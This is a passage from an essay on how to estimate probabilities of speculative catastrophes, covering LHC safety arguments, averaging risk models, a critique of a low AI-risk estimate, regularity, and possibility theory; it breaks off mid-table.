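Johnson's account gives some reason to worry about shared mistakes. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division, and Giddings had been approved for an upcoming visit to CERN. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Reviewers of the collider's engineering did share a mistake. In 2007 one of its magnet units exploded during a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and the reviewers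 had missed it in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

Johnson thinks the sequence of replaced arguments could be a sign of research that began with its conclusion. That is possible, but people also replace arguments for true conclusions, and there may be other arguments for a conclusion when one fails. The history does justify a higher P(not A) for the 2008 paper than its quality alone would suggest, because someone found a reason to doubt each of the two previous main arguments within a year or two.

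Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, approaching the problem from separate theories, and checking a model's predictions about smaller and more common accidents where these exist. They also suggest splitting the assessors into a team that tries to estimate the risk and a team that tries to show that there is one, and having the teams repeatedly criticise each other's work. They think such methods could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude. That is plausible for slips in arithmetic, which a second person will usually catch, but much less plausible for a gap in physics that everyone shares, like the one that misled Kelvin.

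### Guessing the risk if the argument is wrong

P(X | not A) is the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. The example used 1 in 1,000, but no data support that figure. The table varies only the guess for P(X | not A), keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
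|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The answer varies by a factor of 100,000. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests going back to the credence one had before hearing the argument, but that earlier credence also has to be justified. For example, nobody had a well-founded credence about black holes at the LHC before physicists started to argue about them.

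The estimate also depends on what counts as a flaw. If any error counts, flaws are common but mostly harmless, because an argument with a misplaced decimal point can still have a true conclusion. If a flaw must be an error that leaves no reason to think the experiment safe, flaws are rarer but the risk given one is higher. It would be a mistake to combine the high frequency from the first definition with the high risk from the second. Retraction rates and drug charts roughly measure how often flaws occur under the first definition, and there are no statistics for the second.

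For the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable level of harm. Suppose that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the experiment. The destruction of the Earth would then have killed 6.5 billion people, so P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. They say that it would be "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without an argument for it. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, had made a related complaint about RHIC, which was that the published limits on the risk were not small for a disaster of that size. (What to do about tiny probabilities of enormous losses is a separate problem.)

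They are right that nobody has justified a figure below 0.15 per cent, but nobody has justified a higher one either. Their argument establishes that a reader shouldn't believe in a risk of one in a billion just because a single paper has calculated it, but not that the risk is one in a million, or any other number. The LHC has since run without causing a catastrophe, but this barely helps us choose between the two figures, because a safe run was very likely under either.

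If a lack of proof that an action is safe is enough to keep its risk above zero, even dropping a pencil might seem too dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Someone has to judge separately that a black hole at the LHC is a more credible danger than a falling pencil.

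Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong and that readers should accept the reported probability of one in a billion, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. By the same arithmetic, a much worse method could raise the estimate just as much, provided that it gave a high enough number.

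### When one alarming model dominates

Suppose that a forecaster is choosing between two models of a hazard. She gives 10 per cent of her confidence to a model in which the risk is 10 per cent, and 90 per cent to a model in which it is one in a billion. Her mean estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Her median estimate is one in a billion because she puts more than half of her confidence in that figure. The calculation has the same form as the formula for a flawed argument, with the alarming model replacing "not A".

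The reassuring model's estimate makes almost no difference to the mean. If ten years of refinement changed it to one in a million or one in a trillion, her mean would still be 1 per cent. But if she reduced her confidence in the alarming model from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the mean would fall to 0.1 per cent. The mean depends almost entirely on the alarming model's estimate of the risk and her confidence in that model, which in a speculative case may be the two numbers with the least evidence behind them.

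titotal's *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* (2024) takes this to an extreme. A journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that we live in a simulation and that whoever runs it will switch it off. He says he has no idea. When she insists on a number, he gives a 1 per cent chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1 per cent that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to 1 per cent that it lies between 1 in 10 and certainty. A few days later he reads in her newspaper that he has predicted a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

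Her arithmetic is correct. If confidence is spread evenly over each power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, the mean is 1 ÷ ln(10¹⁰⁰), or about 1/230. About nine-tenths of that mean comes from probabilities of at least 1 in 10, and the median is 10⁻⁵⁰. titotal complains that this way of averaging gives high probabilities to hazards that nobody can disprove. The simulation gets a higher figure than asteroids because astronomers have studied asteroids and nobody can study the simulation.

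Commenters replying to titotal mostly blame the cosmologist's numbers. One of them, harfe, sides with the journalist and suspects that the result looks absurd because the cosmologist never believed there was a 1 per cent chance of such a high risk. Will Howard argues that an even spread over powers of ten is a strange way to express ignorance. Vasco Grilo points out that the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is arbitrary, and that the mean approaches zero as the limit does. If the cosmologist had set the limit at 10⁻¹⁰, the mean would have been 1 in 23. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it would have been about 1 in 2,300.

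I think the commenters are right. This is the same problem as the cube factory, except that the answer depends on the choice of lower limit instead of the choice between length and volume. In titotal's test, the cosmologist can press a button that removes any threat of shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If his credence in a shutdown is 1 in 230, he should press it, but titotal would not. Someone who refuses because the button seems riskier than the shutdown has a credence in a shutdown below 1 in 1,000, so the distribution he gave didn't reflect his beliefs. The paradox is a good reason to distrust numbers that people invent under pressure, but it doesn't show that the journalist should have used the median.

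### "Dissolving" AI risk

The dispute over averages has had a larger effect on an estimate for AI. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI once someone invents artificial general intelligence. The fund's own central figure was 15 per cent.

The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7 per cent, and when the same people estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2 per cent. The essay then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had devised for estimating whether there are other civilisations in the universe. A computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each step, multiplied the six answers,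 and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. The 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of the odds, the same average that logarithmic pooling uses.

Most of the results are low because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step at 100 per cent leaves that unchanged. Suppose there are only two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 12.5 per cent, but their arithmetic mean is 25 per cent, the same as multiplying the average for each step, 50 per cent by 50 per cent. Independent random draws show the spread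 of results without changing the arithmetic mean, and the headline figure falls only when someone chooses an average that gives less weight to the high results.

The right average depends on what the 5,000 results represent. The essay describes them as possible worlds and concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3 per cent. If they are possible worlds, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean. That mean must be higher than 1.6 per cent, because the results of 50 per cent or more alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent.

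If the results are instead opinions about one world, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine them, for the reasons that favour logarithmic pooling in general. But the computer made most of these opinions by combining one person's view of how hard AI is to control with another person's view of whether it could take over, so nobody actually holds them. To pool real opinions, one could multiply each person's six answers first and then combine the 42 products. This would also preserve any tendency for people who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the next, which random mixing destroys. The author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

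The author doesn't insist on 1.6 per cent and says that the spread of results matters more than any average. That is the better part of the essay, but the spread comes from 42 people's survey answers, not from 5,000 actual worlds. The fact that half of the results are below 3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below 3 per cent.

### What the mean and the median are for

Suppose there are ten sealed machines. One has a 10 per cent chance of exploding when switched on, and each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. You choose one at random. An insurer who based the price of cover on the median probability would charge almost nothing but pay out on about 1 policy in 100. To break even, she must base the price on the mean.

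The same reasoning applies to a single decision. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the models have weights w₁, w₂ and so on and give risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss is

w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + … = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) × L,

and the sum in brackets is the mean. No other average gives the right answer in general. The median does especially badly, because it ignores how bad the minority case is. With the forecaster's two models, it stays at one in a billion while her confidence in the alarming one rises from nothing to 49 per cent, then jumps to 10 per cent when her confidence passes one half.

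The median has a different use, which is to show what the forecaster would probably conclude if she learned which model was right. In the two-model example, she would most likely settle on one in a billion, but there is a 10 per cent chance that she would settle on 10 per cent, so research that could distinguish the models would be very useful to her.

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point in reply to titotal. He would have preferred the journalist to report that an expert sees a 1 per cent chance that we live in a high-risk world, and he thinks the natural response is to investigate whether we do. Readers of that headline might also have asked the cosmologist why he chose 1 per cent, which he did because he had a hundred slices to fill.

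## Whether asking for a probability already assumes the scenario is plausible

The cosmologist gave his figures only because the journalist would not accept that he had no idea. Many people feel they are in his position when someone asks them for a p(doom). They suspect that naming any percentage, even a small one, concedes that the scenario deserves serious attention.

The argument behind this suspicion is that nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario without first picking it out from everything else that might happen. Once a person has picked it out and admitted that it is possible, she has to give it some probability, and how much she gives depends partly on the fact that she is thinking about this scenario and not another. Her estimate therefore partly reflects her attention to the scenario, although readers will take it as a measure of the evidence.

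It is hard to deny that people have to pick out a scenario before they can estimate its probability. The rest of the argument depends on whether accepting that a scenario is possible commits a person to giving it a probability above zero, and whether listing a scenario affects the probability people give it.

### Does "possible" mean "more than zero"?

Regularity is the rule that anything possible must have a probability above zero (Hájek, *Staying Regular?*). *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) discusses a version in which a rational person gives a claim a credence of 0 only if she is certain that it is false.

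The best-known problem for regularity is a fair coin tossed forever. It could land heads every time. The probability of heads on the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and the probability of heads on every toss can't be higher than that for any n. No ordinary positive number is that small, so the probability seems to be zero, even though the outcome is possible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

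Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and then every later toss must land heads too. The later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should again be x. Therefore

x = ½ × x,

and the only solution is x = 0, with or without infinitesimals. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, rejects the step that gives both series the same probability. One reason for doubting that step is that the later tosses can all land heads even if the first lands tails, so "all heads from the second toss" covers one more case than "all heads from the first".

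Hájek also challenges regularity. He argues that if there are enough possible outcomes, some must have a probability of zero, and that some possible events may have no probability at all. His second point suggests a weaker rule, which allows a person to leave a possible event without a probability, but not to give it a probability of zero. Someone who followed this rule could admit that a catastrophe is possible and still decline to give it a number.

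Easwaran answers four arguments for regularity. One is that a person can't learn something to which she gave a credence of 0, because the usual formula for updating would make her divide by zero. Easwaran replies that other accounts of conditional probability avoid the division. Another is that someone with a credence of 0 in a claim should think it fair to give away a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true, although she might lose by this and can't gain. Easwaran replies that, besides her credence, she knows which outcomes she has ruled out and can use that to break the tie. He gives much the same answer to the argument that 0 simply means "impossible". He does not claim to have refuted regularity for good.

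The remaining argument, about stubbornness, matters most for catastrophes. If a person gives a claim a credence of 0, no evidence to which she gave any chance can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies her starting odds and zero times anything is zero. Easwaran points out that she could still change her mind if she learned something else that had a credence of 0, and that if nobody could ever learn such a thing, it is reasonable for her to keep her credence at 0. This is a good answer for endless coin tosses, or for a dart that lands exactly on a line with no width, but a weak defense for someone who gives zero to extinction by engineered pathogens. A single laboratory report could be evidence for that extinction, and she surely gives some chance to such a report.

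Under the principle of regularity, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible, and gives it a probability at all, should normally give it one above zero. This commits them to almost nothing, because the principle sets no minimum above zero. A fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row, but the probability is about 1 in 10³⁰. Someone who says an AI catastrophe is possible may have a probability that small in mind.

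When people argue about whether a disaster is "really" possible, they lose sight of the fact that admitting it is possible leaves open how likely it is. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, quotes the physicist Frank Close, who called the idea that the collider could end the world "ridiculous". The post asks whether he meant impossible or only very unlikely, and doubts that he knew it to be impossible. The question is fair, but if Close had answered "very unlikely", that would have left open how unlikely, and he might reasonably have kept calling the idea ridiculous.

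### How the list of outcomes sets the number

The suspicion is more justified when it concerns how much probability the scenario gets. As with the cube factory, a person who has no evidence and divides her probability equally gets an answer that depends on how she divides the outcomes. If her options are "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe", she gives the catastrophe 1/2. If they are "AI catastrophe", "some other catastrophe", "stagnation" and "prosperity", she gives the AI catastrophe 1/4. If she then splits the AI catastrophe into an accident, a deliberate attack and a slow loss of control, three of her six options are AI catastrophes, and their total probability is 1/2 again, although she has learned nothing about AI.

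Few people divide their probability equally on purpose. But a slight tendency to do so would be enough to distort small probabilities badly. Suppose that a forecaster's answer is nine parts evidence and one part equal shares, so that

answer = 0.9 × (probability the evidence supports) + 0.1 × (1 ÷ number of outcomes listed).

The 0.1 is only an assumption for the arithmetic, since nobody knows the true size of the effect, which surely varies from person to person.

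| Outcomes listed | Answer if the evidence supports 1% | Answer if the evidence supports 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

When she has only two options, she gives nearly the same answer for both hazards, even though one is 10,000 times as likely as the other given the evidence. A question about the probability of a single scenario also has only two options. In the survey of the public, a change of format cut people's answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands. That survey did not vary the list of outcomes, but its result makes a distortion of this size believable.

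A fear of sounding overconfident, like Ed's about Yellowstone, can have the same effect as equal shares. titotal criticises a forum post about technology for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to steer one into the Earth. The post argues that the technology makes people safer only if the chance of such an attack this century is below 1 in 10,000, and that it would be "overly confident" to believe this. It therefore treats 1 in 10,000 as a daringly low estimate for a scenario that somebody has described. titotal defends the belief that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 on the grounds that hardly anybody wants to kill billions of people, a mission would need dozens or hundreds of people to cooperate, and hitting the Earth is harder than missing it.

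Defenders of the numbers can reply that attention is itself a kind of evidence. People don't pick scenarios at random, and biologists worry about mirror bacteria because they have found reasons to. By Bayes' rule, attention should raise the odds of a hazard by the ratio

P(people discuss it | it is a serious danger) ÷ P(people discuss it | it is not).

Suppose that a typical hazard on a very long list has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. If serious dangers are ten times as likely as harmless ones to attract discussion, then a hazard that people discuss has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. For the chance to reach 1 per cent, serious dangers would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to attract discussion, which is hard to believe because harmless hazards attract discussion too. titotal mentions films about asteroids and killer AI, which make those disasters easy to imagine whether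 or not they are likely. The reasons that experts give may raise the probability much further, but anyone who has examined those reasons shouldn't count the attention as further evidence.

### Room for what nobody has listed

Every list of explanations also leaves some out. A person who gives the listed explanations probabilities that add up to 1 has assumed that one of them is true. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes the standard result that a person who updates by Bayes' rule is almost sure to converge on the true hypothesis if it is on her list (and the list is not too large in a technical sense). If it is not on the list, her beliefs may stay wrong however much evidence she gets, and the standard theory gives her no way to add a new hypothesis later.

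For example, suppose she thinks a coin either is fair or lands heads 90 per cent of the time, but it actually lands heads 10 per cent of the time. After 100 tosses with about 10 heads, she will be wrongly but practically certain that the coin is fair, because her only other hypothesis fits the evidence even worse.

The usual remedy is to add "something else" to the list. But someone then has to decide how much probability to reserve for it, and that choice changes every other number. Suppose a forecaster considers what would cause human extinction if it happened this century, and divides the probability among AI (40 per cent), engineered pathogens (30), nuclear war (20) and natural disasters (10). If she then reserves half for causes nobody has thought of, and keeps the proportions among the others the same, AI falls to 20 per cent, although here too she has learned nothing about AI.

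There is no rule for how much probability a forecaster should reserve for possibilities missing from the list. The reserve probably shouldn't be tiny, since nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons. But choosing between 10 and 60 per cent would require a collection of old lists and a count of how often the true answer was missing from them. No such count is possible for human extinction, because it has never happened.

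A forecaster can still use the reserve to check whether her estimate has risen only because a hazard was brought to her attention. Suppose she gives 6 per cent to extinction this century, of which 2 per cent is for unlisted causes, and then hears of mirror bacteria for the first time. If the name is all she has learned, any probability she gives to mirror bacteria should come out of the 2 per cent, and her total should stay at 6. If she instead adds 1 per cent to the total each time someone describes a new hazard, twenty descriptions will bring her to 26 per cent. Her total may rise for a good reason, such as learning that the mechanism is more workable than she had assumed unknown mechanisms were, but she should be able to say what that reason is.

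### From "if" to "then"

Scenarios can also gain credibility without anyone giving them a number. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes how this happened in debates about the ethics of nanotechnology, where "an imagined future overwhelms the present". A writer begins with an "if" clause, which suggests that some technology might be possible, and continues with a "then" clause, which describes a consequence that needs attention now. By the end of the sentence, the technology seems to be on its way.

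One of his examples is about ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, however remote its success. He also cites the claims that people must prepare for a world of abundance in case molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, and that they must change the criminal law because machines may come to act more independently.

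The mistake is to forget to multiply by the chance that the technology arrives. If that chance is 1 per cent and the consequence would then be 90 per cent likely, the chance of both is 0.9 per cent, but someone who has spent an hour discussing the consequence may estimate it at closer to 90 per cent.

Nordmann also shows how a prediction can become respectable just because other people make wilder ones. A *Guardian* article predicted that in 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. It called this "anything but" far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Nordmann objects that the writer's assessment was not based on consulting any cognitive scientists or medical researchers. A forecaster who gives a probability of 5 per cent because others have said 1 and 50 per cent reasons the same way.

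He contrasts these cases with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. People who heard that warning focused on the "if", the part the evidence was about, and asked whether the trends would continue and whether anything could stop them. He also complains that many writers don't distinguish what the laws of nature allow from what people can build.

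Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann the following year. She argued that if ethicists had to avoid speculative scenarios, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought people should direct their effort wherever it does the most good, which may mean working on an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. Considering only "credible" threats would exclude some that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would show to be worth attention.

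Roache is right that a low probability doesn't make a subject a waste of time. But her advice requires some idea of how low the probability is, and she deliberately sets aside Nordmann's complaint that if-and-then talk makes scenarios seem more probable than they are. That complaint is the one that matters for what we assume when we assign a number. The dispute continued after her, and Grunwald quotes a European research project that in 2009 urged people to "Move away from speculative debate!"

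Asking for probabilities can help with Nordmann's problem. A person who has to estimate the chance that the technology arrives, before she estimates how likely the consequences would be, can't easily forget the "if". Carlsmith's argument about AI includes this first estimate as its first premise. The "if" is easier to forget when someone asks only for the second estimate, or quotes it without the first.

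### Possibilities that point both ways

Sven Ove Hansson calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion only from the possibility that an action will have some effect. Such an argument includes no probability, and no evidence except that nobody can rule the effect out. He thinks these arguments are unavoidable with new technology, because attempts to predict its effects have failed, so people need a way to tell the good ones from the bad. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* addressed this problem for nanotechnology, and *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) set out a five-step procedure.

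1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in other directions.
2. Have scientists examine the arguments, so as to make some more specific and refute others.
3. Test whether the remaining arguments are symmetrical.
4. Judge how serious they are, by asking whether the technology is new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it interferes with complex systems.
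5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend in retrospect, however things turn out.

Looking for opposite effects is an important part of assessing a claim that something might cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone wants to ban a line of AI research because it might lead to human extinction. The same research might also prevent extinction, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic. If "it might" is all that either side can say, the two arguments cancel out and neither supports a decision. Ord and colleagues gave the same reply about the falling pencil.

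The procedure gives much stronger grounds for taking mirror bacteria seriously. One can imagine that making them would save humanity, but nobody has described how, whereas biologists have described in some detail how they might do harm. The two possibilities are therefore no longer symmetrical after scientific examination. The hazard also has all of Hansson's signs of seriousness, because the organism would be new, could multiply and spread, and would interfere with whole ecosystems. These findings don't yield a probability, but they give a reason to treat this possibility differently from the countless others that nobody can exclude, and that reason does not depend on how many people are talking about it.

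The test is limited by the imagination of whoever applies it. An opposite effect can't cancel a hazard if nobody has thought of it, so a hazard that specialists have studied for years may look lopsided partly because nobody has spent as long on its possible benefits. The reverse happens when an industry pays people to think of benefits.

Hansson shares some of Nordmann's impatience. In an article on the ethics of brain research, *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, he writes that unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and can do harm if they draw attention from more urgent problems. He accepts them more readily in basic moral philosophy, where people use extreme cases to test a principle, but only if there is reason to think the principle should hold in such cases.

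### Knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it

Nordmann worries that people come to believe in futures they have merely imagined. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, worry instead that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it. Their main subject is climate change, but their evidence comes from other disasters. A study of floods in India found that the damage kept growing despite timely forecasts, because people were indifferent to the warnings. Before the Ruiz volcano in Colombia erupted, scientists had assessed the risk accurately and tried hard to educate the public, but the mudflows still took many people by surprise.

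Dupuy and Grinbaum trace this to a lack of experience. People act on information and on analogies with past experience, and a unique catastrophe offers neither. They argue that real people then find it irrational to choose a probability without any reason, so instead of calculating, they do nothing if that is an option. A list of scenarios makes this worse, because anyone who dislikes one scenario can turn her attention to another.

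Their remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that people take it seriously enough to prevent it. This is openly paradoxical, since a catastrophe that people prevent was not part of the future. They try to manage the paradox by giving the catastrophe a "vanishing, non-zero weight", which they insist is not a probability and has nothing to do with how often such things happen. They illustrate this attitude by quoting the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through but that his job was to make sure it did not.

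It is a fair description of how some people in charge of safety think, and it may be a good way to keep them alert. But it can't help anyone decide which catastrophes to treat as fixed. Nobody can use a weight that is not a probability to work out whether mirror bacteria deserve more money than asteroids, and somebody could adopt the same attitude towards the cosmologist's simulation. The floods and the volcano are hazards with good evidence behind them, so they show that people ignore sound warnings, which is no reason to think that people underrate speculative ones.

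Still, Dupuy and Grinbaum describe a real phenomenon, and it is compatible with the suspicion about attention. The same person may overstate a risk when an interviewer asks about it and ignore it for the rest of the year. Someone who writes "5 per cent" for human extinction by 2100 but has never otherwise thought about the subject may be doing both. If so, her figure is a poor guide to what she believes, whether the true figure is higher or lower.

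### The case for giving a number anyway

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences and revise them by Bayes' rule, have a strong reply to the suspicion that asking for a probability assumes the scenario is plausible. Someone can answer "one in a billion" without granting that it is. A coherent person's credence in an AI catastrophe also doesn't depend on who asked or how many other outcomes were on the form, because the probabilities on any list have to add up to the same total. If real people's answers do depend on the list, they are making a mistake, and they can only correct it once they have written their answers down.

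Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the issue, because people still have to decide what to do. Suppose that a measure costing £10 million would remove the risk of a catastrophe, and that a government values the loss at £10 trillion. If it turns the measure down because the benefit isn't worth the price, it acts as though the probability were below 1 in a million. Officials who turn it down because they say the risk can't be quantified have still made that choice, but they have given no reasoning for others to check. If they stated a probability, such as 1 in 10 million, others could at least challenge it.

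The blogger Scott Alexander, as titotal reports, argues that a made-up number often contains more information than "I don't know". Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so her guess tells other people something. titotal replies that her guess is useful because the population has natural limits. Tanzania isn't a microstate and doesn't have more people than the largest countries, so she can't be wrong by more than about five orders of magnitude. The probability of extinction from bioterrorism has no such limits, so a guess about it can be wrong by far more.

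The Bayesian reply refutes the claim that naming a number concedes plausibility. It is also right that decisions can imply probabilities, but they may imply only a range. If an official is weighing expected losses at all, and would buy the measure for £10 million but not for £100 million, she acts as though the probability were between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. She may have no exact figure in mind, and she does not need a single percentage to make the decision.

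The suspicion is partly right, because when evidence is thin, the wording of the question and the list of alternatives can largely determine the answer. This has little effect on estimates for asteroids, where astronomers' data would outweigh a slight pull towards 50 per cent. But if someone gives a probability of 2 per cent for a hazard they have only just heard of, the wording and alternatives could account for nearly all of that figure. The distortion mostly pushes small probabilities up, so readers have more reason to doubt a high estimate for an unfamiliar hazard than a low one, unless the forecaster can explain how they reached the high estimate.

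Which scenarios get a probability also depends on which ones people have noticed, and careful answers can't correct for that. A forecaster asked in 2020 about AI, asteroids and pandemics could have given excellent answers without mentioning mirror bacteria, because nobody had asked her about them.

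## Whether possibility and probability can be combined in one calculus

Someone who knows nothing about a hazard cannot express that ignorance well with a single probability, because 50 per cent means that a catastrophe is as likely as not and 1 per cent means that it is very unlikely. Several mathematical systems let people express ignorance directly, usually with two numbers instead of one. Their supporters think these systems suit speculative catastrophes better than probability does. Whether they are right depends partly on what happens when someone has to convert the two numbers into one.

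### Possibility and necessity

Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, explained the difference between possibility and probability using the example of Hans, who eats eggs for breakfast. The possibility of a given number of eggs is how easily Hans could eat that many, and its probability is how likely he is to do so.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
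| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hans could easily eat four eggs but never does, so a high possibility doesn't imply a high probability. But if he can't eat a certain number of eggs, the probability that he eats that many must be zero.

In this example, possibility is a fact about Hans's appetite. In *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, Dubois and Prade contrast it with an older idea from the English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured how much an event would surprise a person, given what she knows. Shackle's version is more useful for catastrophes. An event has a possibility of 1 if nothing known counts against it, and 0 if what is known rules it out.

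Probabilities of exclusive events add up, but possibilities follow a different rule:

Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B),

where Π stands for possibility. The possibility that Hans eats five or more eggs is 0.8, the value for five. In Shackle's terms, an event is only as surprising as the least surprising way it could happen.

This rule removes one of the problems with lists of outcomes. If a forecaster splits AI catastrophes into accidents, attacks and slow losses of control, and gives each a possibility of 1, their combined possibility is still 1. The cube factory puzzle also disappears, because someone who knows nothing about the cubes can give every side length a possibility of 1, and do the same for every volume. But the rule also prevents small dangers from adding up. Twenty exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 per cent, have a total probability of 20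 per cent, whereas twenty routes with a possibility of 0.1 each have a combined possibility of only 0.1.

The second number is necessity, which is one minus the possibility of the opposite:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Something has to happen, so the catastrophe, its absence, or both must have a possibility of 1. The table shows four states of knowledge.

| What is known | Possibility of catastrophe | Necessity of catastrophe | Possibility of no catastrophe | Necessity of no catastrophe |
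|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Some evidence against it | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Some evidence for it | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| It will certainly happen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An event can have a necessity above zero only if its possibility is 1, so both measures can be placed on a single line that runs from impossible, through fully possible but not at all certain, to certain. "Cannot be ruled out" is in the middle of this line. The middle doesn't mean a probability of 50 per cent, because a person who knows nothing could put twenty mutually exclusive outcomes there, and they can't all have that probability.

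### Possibility as a limit on probability

Zadeh proposed only a loose connection between possibility and probability. Making an event less possible tends to make it less probable, he thought, but not the other way round, and he called this a heuristic observation instead of a law. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, use a stricter condition:

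N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A).

An event must be at least as probable as it is certain, and at least as possible as it is probable. For someone who knows nothing about a catastrophe, this condition allows any probability from 0 to 1.

A little knowledge tightens the limits. Suppose an expert on nuclear winter is 50 per cent confident that a certain war would put between 10 and 30 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and 90 per cent confident that the figure would be between 5 and 50 million. Dubois and Prade's method gives a possibility of 1 to amounts in the narrow range, 0.5 to the rest of the wide range, and 0.1 to everything outside it. More than 50 million tonnes therefore has a possibility of 0.1 and a necessity of 0, so its probability is between 0 and 10 per cent. The expert doesn't have to say how the remaining 10 per cent divides between amounts below 5 million tonnes and amounts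 above 50 million.

Very small probabilities combine almost as possibilities do. If one route to a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 10 million, the probability of one or the other is about 1 in 10,000, the larger of the two. Dubois and Prade credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with this observation. An assessor who works in orders of magnitude can therefore usually ignore all but the most likely route. This fails if there are very many routes, since a thousand of them at 1 in 10 million each can add up to 1 in 10,000.

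In *Possibilistic Risk and Counterfactual Probabilities*, Whalen, Taylor and Cohen (2008) proposed a measure of possibility for events whose probability nobody can distinguish from zero, such as the escape of dangerous material from a high-containment laboratory. Only a few such events are on record, spread over long periods, and people added safeguards after each one. Whalen and colleagues wanted to compare the risks of these hazards, and a measure of possibility may be enough to rank them. But a ranking doesn't show whether the worst hazard has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

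### Converting one into the other

Suppose a forecaster gives three outcomes for a new technology probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Dubois and Prade convert these into possibilities by adding to each outcome's probability the probabilities of all the less likely outcomes. The last column shows one way of converting the possibilities back into probabilities.

| Outcome | Probability | Possibility | Converted back |
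|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.7 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Regional disaster | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
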